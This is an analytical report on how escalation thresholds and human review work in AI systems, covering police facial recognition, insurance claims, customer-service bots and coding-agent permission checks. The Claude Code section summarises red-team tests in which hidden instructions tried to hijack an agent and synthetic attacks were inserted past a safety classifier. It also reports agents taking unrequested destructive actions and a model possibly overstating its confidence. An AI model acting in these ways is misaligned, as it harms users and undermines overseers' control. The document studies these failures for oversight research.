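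The settings figures look more like drift. Trust built up on one kind of task would justify a rule for that kind of task, but most of the rules are far broader. Gusto, a payroll software company, adopted auto mode because engineers who had tired of the prompts were starting to bypass the checks entirely. Users also approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently exercise judgement when the question is worth their time. But as Anthropic acknowledges, most of the individual requests probably concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading.

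The share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Part of that growth is expected regardless of people's attitudes, because the measure counts anyone who has ever written a rule.

Under the break-even rule, a user's threshold can fall for three reasons. The user may have learned that the agent is right more often than they had assumed, so fewer of its actions need checking. The user may find each check more tiresome, so fewer seem worth making. Or the user may bear little of the damage, as when an employee lets an agent delete a company's records, unlike a programmer who loses their own weekend project to a bad command. All three lead to the same change in the settings file. To tell them apart, we would need to know how often each user's agent had made mistakes before the user loosened its permissions, and neither set of figures includes that.

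### The UK police face search

In 2024, British police chiefs raised a threshold because of evidence that their system was biased, then lowered it again within weeks. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV or a phone, and the system compares it with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the tests that revealed the bias.

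The software scores each custody photograph for similarity to the picture and returns those that reach the match threshold. If none does, the system abstains and returns nothing. The threshold does not let the system decide anything alone. A trained operator compares every returned photograph with the picture by eye, then an investigating officer does the same and must find other evidence before acting. Lowering the threshold makes the system abstain less often, which gives officers more matches to check.

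Control of the threshold is divided. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the policing minister describes the Home Office as the provider of the system and police forces as its users (Jones, 2025). A chief constable sets one threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), and the Home Office issues no guidance on what it should be, according to a later answer, also titled *Police* (Jones, 2026). The forces have a legal duty to consider how their methods affect different groups, while the Home Office buys the software and pays for the testing.

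The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the software, version 5.5 of a Cognitec product. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes searches with pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets). The researchers ran 3,513 searches for people who had a photograph in a reference set of about 180,000, and 3,914 for people who did not, so any match in the second group was false.

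At a threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches and found 91.9% of the people who were in the set. At 0.8, it made false matches, which were very unevenly spread.

| Group searched for | Searches returning a false match at a threshold of 0.8 |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
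| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

A search for an Asian person who was not in the set was 100 times as likely to return a false match as the same search for a white person. An average across all groups would have hidden most of this difference. A false match puts at risk the person whose custody photograph the software returns, while the unknown person in the search picture loses nothing.

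These rates do not apply directly to police work. The real database is about 100 times as large as the test set, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike. CCTV images are also often worse than those in the test, and the laboratory notes that image quality may affect which threshold is suitable.

According to NPCC documents reported by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The NPCC then ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change the following month. The policing inspectorate's dates differ slightly. It found that the NPCC told chief constables about the higher threshold in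 November 2024 and reduced it later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

The Home Office and the NPCC would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. It is probably below 0.9, because the Home Office reports that in test searches where the right person was in the set, the software found them over 99% of the time at the police setting, compared with 91.9% at 0.9.

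Out of every 100 searches, 42 returned a possible match only at the lower threshold. At 25,000 searches a month, that is roughly 10,500. Whether the NPCC was right to reverse the change depends largely on how many of those extra matches were correct, and for which groups of people. The laboratory results don't show this. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed about 8% of the software's correct matches in the test, but the NPCC's change removed three quarters of all matches in practice. Blurry pictures of the right person may often score poorly, in which case the higher threshold removed many good leads. Or a large share of the lost matches may have been wrong. Officers could have checked a sample of the matches between the two thresholds, but Wilding and Boffey report no such check.

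There is a reasonable case for the reversal. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved, which harms the victims as well as the police. Lowering the threshold also didn't reduce the forces' review work, so their motive differs from that of an insurer cutting its clerks' hours. If officers reliably reject false matches, the lower setting produces more leads and does little harm.

The evidence that they do so is poor. The inspectorate found that investigators did not always look for other evidence before acting on a match. In a Home Office survey of 779 users of the database, about a third did not know that a match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identity. National rules require each force to audit 1% of its searches. According to NPCC figures quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*, two forces audited the required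 number and ten audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who could not access the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

The forces could tell within weeks how many leads they had lost, but nobody was counting the people wrongly suspected. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025. But Wilding and Boffey point out that nobody knows how many people police questioned after a false match, and the inspectorate could not establish with certainty whether the bias had led to any wrongful arrests. The inspectorate also found that forces generally couldn't show that the searches had improved their performance. The forces were therefore complaining about a drop in the number of leads with little evidence of how useful those leads had been.

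The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, had no part in the decision. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), dated 5 December 2025, says the office had learned of the bias only the week before. Its deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025), a Home Office minister's answer to Parliament, states that the department briefed the ICO before publishing the test report. Both accounts can be true, because the report was published on 4 December. The same answer shows that the Home Office received its first findings between March and October 2024 and that ministers knew of the bias by October 2024. The ICO therefore learned of the bias more than a year after the people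 it regulates, and long after they had raised and lowered the threshold.

To address the bias, the government plans to replace the software with a product from the company Idemia. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that in laboratory tests the new software found every person who was in the test set, with no false matches for any group, across a range of thresholds. In December 2025 the Home Office expected police to begin trying it early in 2026. In February 2026, Hanson told Parliament that the trial would start in the coming months (Hanson, 2026, *Biometrics*), and Jones gave the same answer in late March. The Home Office now plans to make it available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. In response to the inspectorate's report in November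 2026, the campaign group Big Brother Watch criticised the police for still using the old software at biased settings.

Police forces might have had a less biased system sooner if the Home Office, which decided on upgrades, had updated the software. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec said that several later versions were more accurate and much less biased than the one in the police database. With the old software, the chief constable who set the threshold had to choose between bias and lost leads.

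New software would make that choice easier, but someone would still have to set the threshold. *Facial Recognition Technology* (March 2026), a letter from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights to the home secretary, asked whether police would have to keep to the settings at which the new software showed no bias. Bias depends on the setting. Even the old software made no false matches for any group at a threshold of 0.9, although it still found Black people less often than white people. The government plans a law that would require independent evidence that police systems don't discriminate, and a regulator with the power to pause their use. Unless that law also covers settings, a force could show that its system doesn't discriminate at one threshold and then use it at another.

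### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, splits responsibility for human oversight of high-risk systems between the provider and the operator, which it calls the deployer. The Act does not bind British police. Annex III lists most high-risk uses, including remote biometric identification, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, and pricing for life and health insurance. It does not list settling pet insurance claims or writing software.

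Article 14 deals mainly with the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

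Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to believe that following the instructions could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. But the article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources to carry out oversight. The number of reviewers, which determined the threshold at U.S. Bank, is therefore largely the deployer's choice, as long as the reviewers have the support they need.

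Neither article mentions a confidence threshold, a minimum share of cases for human review or a maximum error rate. Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, but not that they see each case. A lender could probably automate 95% of its credit decisions and still comply, as long as competent staff monitored the system and could overrule it.

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, requiring at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate. British police already expect both the trained operator and the investigator to check a match. The Act's two-person rule does not limit how many false matches the software may send to reviewers.

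A threshold can still become binding through the provider's instructions. Article 13 requires the provider to state in them how accurate the system is and which oversight measures it needs. If the instructions specify that the system must not act alone below a confidence of 0.95, an operator that lowers the threshold to 0.80 breaches Article 26. Under Article 99, it risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the instructions permit any setting above 0.50, the same change does not breach them.

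An operator that ignores the permitted range might legally become the provider. Article 25 gives a provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. A very low threshold could arguably qualify, but a setting the provider had planned for would not.

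Providers therefore have more direct control over thresholds under the Act than regulators do, but they have a commercial reason not to use it. Their customers, the operators, want to choose their own settings, and when a provider permits a wide range, the operator takes much of the blame for a bad choice.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 111, as adopted in 2024, also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. It does not specify whether a new threshold would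 count as a change of design.

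## What happens when coverage becomes a target

Companies that automate customer service or claims often make coverage a target. The threshold can then fall because a manager needs a better number on a dashboard, without anyone discussing how much error is acceptable. Microsoft's *Deflection overview*, a guide for companies building service agents in its Copilot Studio software, presents keeping requests away from staff as a top priority. It puts the cost of a call with a human representative at about $5 to $10, and the cost of a session the agent resolves at about 50 cents. In Communications of the ACM's *Automating Call Centers with AI*, Matthias Goehler, a regional technology chief at the software company Zendesk, says 80% automation is the realistic level and expects text channels such as chat and email to reach it within a year or two.

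### What the measures count

Decagon's *Deflection rate*, a software vendor's guide, defines containment as the share of contacts entering a channel, such as a chatbot, that stay there instead of moving to a person. Deflection is a broader measure, which Microsoft defines as the share of requests completed through self-service that staff would otherwise have handled. Companies that process claims or invoices use the straight-through rate, the share of transactions that the system completes with no human involvement. Microsoft's *Agent business value metrics reference* calls this the touchless rate. Allianz and Lemonade publish such figures.

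Microsoft acknowledges that each organisation defines deflection differently. Zendesk counts a conversation as deflected if it does not end in escalation, even if it ends with the default reply that the bot sends when it hasn't understood. A bot that sends this reply has abstained, so a deflection rate can be higher than coverage. Zendesk's stricter category, "AI agent-handled", requires that the bot understood the last message and that nobody tried to escalate. Zendesk warns that this category can still include customers who gave up or were unhappy.

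Suppose a bot has 1,000 conversations in a month. In 350 the customer confirms that the answer helped, and in 250 the customer gets an answer and goes silent. In 100 the bot doesn't understand and the customer leaves. A person takes over the remaining 300. The deflection rate is 70% by Zendesk's definition, 60% if silence counts as success only after an answer, and 35% if customers have to confirm that the answer helped.

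A vendor can also change how the metric is defined. Zendesk used to calculate its automated resolution rate from "verified" resolutions alone, where further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. On 18 May 2026 it began to include "contained" resolutions, where the AI handled a request without human involvement but nothing confirms that the customer was satisfied. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) told customers that their rate might rise. A team with 400 verified and 200 contained resolutions in 1,000 conversations would see its rate go from 40% to 60%. Zendesk also recalculated up to two years of past data to keep charts consistent, but if that team had set a 50% target the previous year, under the old definition, it would now have met it.

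### Ways to reach 90%

An operator can raise these rates in at least five ways:

- improve the model, so that more cases score above the threshold
- lower the threshold
- keep hard cases out of the count
- make a person harder to reach
- count people who gave up as resolved

The target was meant to reward only the first of these methods. The hypothetical insurer with 10,000 claims shows how hard it is for an outsider to tell them apart. At a threshold of 0.95, its software settles 7,000 claims with 98.8% accuracy. Management now sets a coverage target of 90%.

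| How the insurer reaches 90% | Claims the software settles | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, threshold still 0.95 | 9,000 | 145 | 98.4% |
| Same model, threshold lowered to 0.80 | 9,000 | 305 | 96.6% |
| Same model and threshold, about 2,200 hard claims left out of the count | 7,000 | 85 | 98.8% |

The first row assumes that the better model gets 3% of the extra 2,000 claims wrong, the same rate as for claims now scored between 0.95 and 0.99. In the last row, the insurer relabels most of its difficult claims as outside the scheme and sends them straight to clerks, as it did before. This method has the best accuracy of the three, even though nothing changes for customers. Decagon describes the same effect in chatbots, which can have high containment because the company sends them only easy questions.

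Lowering the threshold is also much quicker than building a better model. A manager could easily argue that automating 2,000 more claims justifies the small fall in accuracy, even though the error rate among those claims is 11%.

Making human staff harder to reach has drawn the most public resentment. Gartner (2026), a research firm, surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March. Half said that generative AI made service easier, but 87% called the option of reaching a person essential. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, businesses in California must try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or call them back. Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026), quoting Ars Technica, adds that a company can instead schedule the conversation within one business day. The rule does little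 for customers who have received a wrong answer and believe it, because they don't know that they need a person.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four ways that pursuing a measure can break its connection with the goal behind it, and all four can affect an escalation threshold.

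In their "regressional" variant, picking the option with the best measured result also selects for favourable measurement error. Suppose the insurer tolerates 2% errors and tests a threshold of 0.80 on 100 claims that the software would settle. The true error rate is 3.4%, but about one such sample in three will contain two errors or fewer. If the insurer draws a new sample whenever the test fails, the chance of passing within three attempts is about 70%. A larger sample would make a lucky pass less likely. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method addresses this problem for a single test by capping the chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit.

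"Extremal" failures occur when the target pushes a system into a range where the old pattern no longer holds. The insurer may have checked its scores only on claims above 0.90 and found them accurate. Claims below that score may include more handwritten invoices or attempted fraud, for which the scores could be far too high. A 90% target would require the insurer to automate these lower-scoring claims, which its earlier checks did not cover.

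The "causal" variant can occur without ignorance or bad luck. If the insurer kept its threshold at 0.95 for years and coverage rose whenever the software improved, managers would come to treat coverage as a sign of quality. If they then lowered the threshold to raise coverage, coverage would rise without any improvement in the software and would no longer be a reliable sign of quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing students' grades, which doesn't improve their learning.

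In the "adversarial" variant, other people pursue their own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named after a supposed episode in colonial India in which a reward for dead cobras led people to breed them. A service manager whose bonus depends on containment can remove the button for reaching a person, and a vendor can adopt a broad definition of "resolved". A model trained to meet the target might also overstate its confidence.

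How much damage a target does depends on how far the measure can differ from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, the harm is slight. If very large discrepancies are common enough compared with large differences in the goal itself, a higher measure goes with a worse result among the top scorers. Similarly, in customer service, if a better model adds a few percentage points to containment and hiding the phone number adds thirty, the companies with the highest containment rates may serve their customers worst.

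### Errors that stay out of the figures

Calculating the accuracy figures for the 10,000 claims requires knowing how many errors the software made. An insurer often won't know, because it learns about errors mainly from the cases that people review. When a clerk decides an escalated claim, the insurer can compare the decision with the one the software would have made. At a threshold of 0.95, clerks see 3,000 claims, including 570 that the software would have got wrong. At 0.80, they see 1,000 claims, including 350 such errors. The other 220 errors now reach customers without a clerk seeing them.

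The insurer then hears about a mistake only if someone complains. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025) reports a Q3 2025 survey of more than 20,000 consumers in 14 countries. Only 29% tell the company directly after a bad experience, and 30% tell no one. If 29% of the insurer's 305 errors led to complaints, it would record 88 of them. Its apparent error rate would be 1.0%, lower than the true rate of 1.2% before it lowered the threshold.

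Qualtrics asked about experiences people had already recognised as bad, so the real share of errors that lead to complaints is probably smaller still. A customer whom the insurer overpaid has no reason to complain, and one whose claim it wrongly refused may not realise the refusal was a mistake.

An Air Canada chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares in 2022, and a British Columbia tribunal ordered the airline to pay compensation in 2024. A customer who believes such an answer ends the chat without asking for a person, so the conversation would count as a success under both containment and deflection. Microsoft's reference calls abandonment the "fail-quietly signal", but customers who get a confident wrong answer may not abandon the conversation.

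The kind of sampling that U.S. Bank stopped in 2012 would reveal these errors. But it costs money and can only lower the reported accuracy, so a team with a coverage target has little reason to ask for it.

### Companies that reversed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known example of a company that automated customer service and then partly reversed the change. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also claimed that customer satisfaction was on a par with human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*).

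In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reports that the company began recruiting so that customers could always reach a person. An executive has little to gain from such an admission, so it is fairly good evidence that Klarna had put too much weight on cost.

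The change was smaller than many headlines suggested. Klarna had two new freelance agents at the time, and a spokesperson said the company was still "very much" AI-first. By November 2025, Siemiatkowski was telling investors that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). There is also no sign that Klarna had set its escalation threshold too low. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the bot in 2024, complained that it recited documents and quickly passed him to human support.

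In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 customer service job cuts after introducing an AI voice bot, but it later reversed the decision. The bank had said the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. That is about nine fewer calls per job per working day, which seems a weak basis for the cuts even if the figure was right. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones.

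The bank withdrew the cuts in August and apologised to the staff. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). It did not confirm the union's account of rising calls or say whether the bot had given bad answers. If the union was right, the bank had measured the calls the bot handled but missed those that still reached staff.

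### What the surveys measure

In the Qualtrics survey, nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit, almost four times the rate for AI use in general. The survey's size and international range are strengths, but it asked what people felt they had gained, not whether the AI was wrong or should have escalated. The release also gives no comparable figure for human agents, and Qualtrics sells software for measuring customer experience. The same report found that consumer experience had improved in every industry it covered, so AI service was not lowering satisfaction overall.

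Sinch (2026), a Swedish company that sells communications infrastructure, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers at large companies in ten countries in January and February 2026. The survey found that 74% had shut down or withdrawn an AI agent for customer communications because of a governance failure. Among those that described their safeguards as fully mature, the figure was 81%.

These withdrawals provide little evidence about coverage targets. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) lists the main causes as exposure of customers' personal data (31%), false or invented answers (22%) and a lack of records for auditing (16%). A lower threshold could contribute to false answers, but the survey didn't cover thresholds. In ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, only 16% of respondents name lower operating costs as their main motive and 36% name customer satisfaction,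 though executives may prefer to cite customer satisfaction.

It is also unclear which organisations the 74% describes. Sinch applies it to enterprises in general in its press release, but to organisations that had deployed an agent in its article. The difference matters because only 62% of respondents had live agents when they answered. The rate also varies by region, from 63% in Sinch's North American edition to 83% in its Asia-Pacific edition.

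Sinch attributes the higher rate among companies with mature safeguards to better monitoring, which catches failures that others miss. This explanation is consistent with the problem of missing feedback, but companies may also have built strong safeguards because an agent had already failed. Technical leaders reported withdrawals more often than business leaders (77% versus 69%), so the people who set coverage targets may know less about failures than the people who run the systems.

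The expected savings don't always appear either. In a separate survey of 1,303 senior leaders across several industries, Gartner (2026) found that only 24% of customer service leaders could show positive financial returns from AI. The staffing firm Robert Half surveyed 2,000 American hiring managers, and 32% said their organisation had cut a role because of AI or automation and later rehired for it. But IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* cautions against reading this as a third of all companies, and the survey covers every kind of job. These results suggest that some operators misjudge how much automation pays, but they don't show how many lowered a threshold to reach a target.

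### Paying for each resolution

Some vendors charge for each conversation that their AI resolves, so the definition of a resolution determines what they earn. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its service agent, Fin. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as a conversation in which the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second kind an "assumed resolution" and charges for it even if the customer left frustrated. When a company uses Fin with other helpdesk software, 24 hours of customer silence counts as an assumed resolution. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes Intercom as charging only when the customer confirms the resolution, which is stricter than Intercom's own terms.

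Several of those terms do protect the operator. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin's last message was a clarifying question, or if Fin escalates because the customer asked for a person. It cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for help. Intercom still earns money on some handoffs, because it charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the operator designed to end with a person.

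Operators can set Fin, Intercom's AI agent, to collect information from customers who ask for a person. If a customer stops replying at that stage, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges the operator for it, even though the customer asked for human help and didn't get it.

At Microsoft's estimated prices, a false resolution benefits both the operator and Intercom in the short run. The operator pays $0.99 instead of $5 to $10 for a human contact, and Intercom earns $0.99 instead of nothing. The operator loses that saving if the customer contacts it again or switches to another company. Intercom refunds the fee if the customer reopens the conversation, but its terms mention no refund if the customer phones instead.

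Zendesk has a stricter test. Its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which describes the rules before the May 2026 change, explains that a language model checks after a waiting period whether the AI solved the customer's problem. Zendesk still charges only for verified resolutions. The check should exclude many customers who gave up, but Zendesk runs it and earns money when a conversation passes. The check also covers only the text of the conversation, so it can't confirm that a promised refund arrived.

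An older Zendesk feature counted some unresolved requests as resolved, even though nobody was trying to game the count. It sent customers links to help articles, and treated a request as resolved if the customer opened one and nobody replied publicly within 72 hours. In the comments under James (2024), *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one business customer reported a test on about 100 requests, in which the feature had failed to resolve about 30%. The customer's staff took more than 72 hours to answer during busy periods, so requests still waiting for a person were counted as solved by AI. Under this rule, an operator could raise its automation rate by employing too few people. This was one customer's count, and a Zendesk employee replied that over 90% of tickets were resolved within 72 hours and promised a review.

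### Would a better target solve the problem?

Many people in the industry accept that containment is a poor goal and propose rewarding solved problems instead. Michael Darwal, an executive at the outsourcing company ibex, argues in destinationCRM's *5 Reasons AI Is Underperforming in CX, and How to Fix It* that resolution should be the defining measure, because containment can hide repeat contacts. Zendesk makes a similar argument for charging only for verified outcomes. Microsoft recommends first-contact resolution, the share of cases solved on the first attempt with no return contact within seven days.

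These targets would stop some of the worst practices. If customers had to confirm a resolution, an operator would gain nothing from customers who gave up. Counting repeat contacts would expose a bot that sends people away with useless answers. But both measures work only if customers recognise an error and can report it. A customer can sincerely thank a chatbot for wrong advice, and may discover the mistake long after the seven days are over. Repeat contacts also fall when people stop trying, so an operator can improve that measure by hiding the phone number. Klarna announced a 25% drop in repeat inquiries about a year before its chief executive said that quality had suffered.

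Even a perfect count of correct decisions would reward lowering the threshold. At a threshold of 0.95, the insurer's software settles 6,915 claims correctly. At 0.80 it settles 8,695 correctly, and with no threshold it settles 9,345. The count rises because the software is right about 65% of the time even on claims that score below 0.80, so a manager with this target would do best by never sending a claim to a clerk.

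The target has to subtract something for errors. If each correct decision earns one point and each error costs k points, automating a claim with confidence p raises the expected score when:

p > k / (1 + k)

k must be about 16 to reproduce the break-even threshold of 0.94, so one error would cancel 16 correct decisions. Fin's pricing sets k at zero. Intercom earns $0.99 for a resolution and nothing for an ordinary escalation, and a wrong answer costs it at most the fee, so Intercom rarely loses by letting Fin attempt an answer. A contract could add a penalty for each error, but customers don't report most errors, so someone would have to check a random sample of conversations that Fin handled alone.

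## When removing human review does little harm, or helps

Escalating a case protects people only if the reviewer stops mistakes the system would otherwise make, and reviewers often don't. If reviewers rarely caught errors, even a coverage target that subtracted points for errors would still favour less review.

The break-even rule assumed that clerks decide each claim afresh. Many reviewers only approve or reject what the system proposes, so their value depends on their catch rate, r, the share of the system's errors that they stop. With p for the system's confidence and L for the loss from an error, as before, each review prevents an expected loss of:

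(1 − p) × r × L

Among the invented insurer's claims scored between 0.90 and 0.95, 7% are wrong, and each error does $100 of harm. Review costs $4 per claim, which is worthwhile if the clerk stops every error, because that prevents $7 of harm per claim. If the clerk stops only one error in seven, review prevents just $1 of harm per claim, and automating these claims would leave people better off overall.

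### Dangerous commands in Claude Code

The most detailed evidence of a low catch rate comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to explain why auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic suspected that this was partly due to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts click "approve" without reading them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

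The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same set.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands from 937 to 943. The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

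Anthropic then looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

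Outside companies also tested the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response to the results, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read. None of these attacks worked on the three Claude models tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% worked on Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so this test is weak evidence of how well the classifier works.

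On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default the following week in most Claude apps on its main individual and team plans. The published measurements come only from Claude Code, so they support this extension less strongly. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let it work for longer, so it had a reason to want this result. But it published the raw counts, and an outside vendor ran the sessions. A few favourable choices of method could not explain a gap of 800 to 6.

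A bigger weakness is that the testers had nothing to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and a programmer responsible for a company's live database would probably read more carefully. But the testers should have been helped by knowing they were being evaluated, and by the commands being clearly dangerous, since real mistakes are often harder to spot.

Fatigue explains less of the result than the fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% suggests, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had much chance to tire. Unless the vendor placed the commands at random, some of the fall may also have come from fast clickers reaching 50 prompts more often than careful readers.

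The figures from real sessions are harder to interpret because flagged sessions aren't a random sample. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, and five in each contained serious harm. If the pipeline flagged 80 manual sessions and 208 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones would contain serious harm, although the modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't give the numbers needed to rule this out. Users also choose their mode, and those who keep manual approval may work on riskier systems. Some commands in the manual sessions may also have run without a prompt, under users' standing permission rules.

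An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a less favorable figure for the classifier, which missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change may not want it to overwrite the project's history. A careful user could catch this kind of error because they know what they meant. Anthropic called the switch to auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who check every action carefully.

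*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the classifier missed many more dangerous actions when requests were deliberately ambiguous. The paper attributes this to a different workload and does not see it as contradicting Anthropic's figures.

### Fewer and better prompts

Anthropic compared its classifier with people's existing habits, but not with a system that asks people less often and explains each request better.

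Developers' approval habits are poor. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavier users hear of more incidents, but knowing the risk evidently doesn't make people read the prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

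Some prompts are also hard to judge however carefully people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 and prompts with too little information to 31; some incidents involved both. The prompts showed commands rather than their effects on files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

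Approval prompts in plainer language may work much better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action, each described in plain language, blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment.

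Asking less often did not help by itself. In another group, a model handled the safer actions and left each participant ten prompts, and participants blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions it asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions.

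Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers in one respect. More than a third of the actions they reviewed should have been refused, so they had good reason to keep looking, whereas each tester saw only one planted command. But some of the unrequested actions were mild, and participants may have welcomed them. For example, most let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. The two catch rates are therefore not directly comparable, though the gap suggests that people can catch far more than 13.6%.

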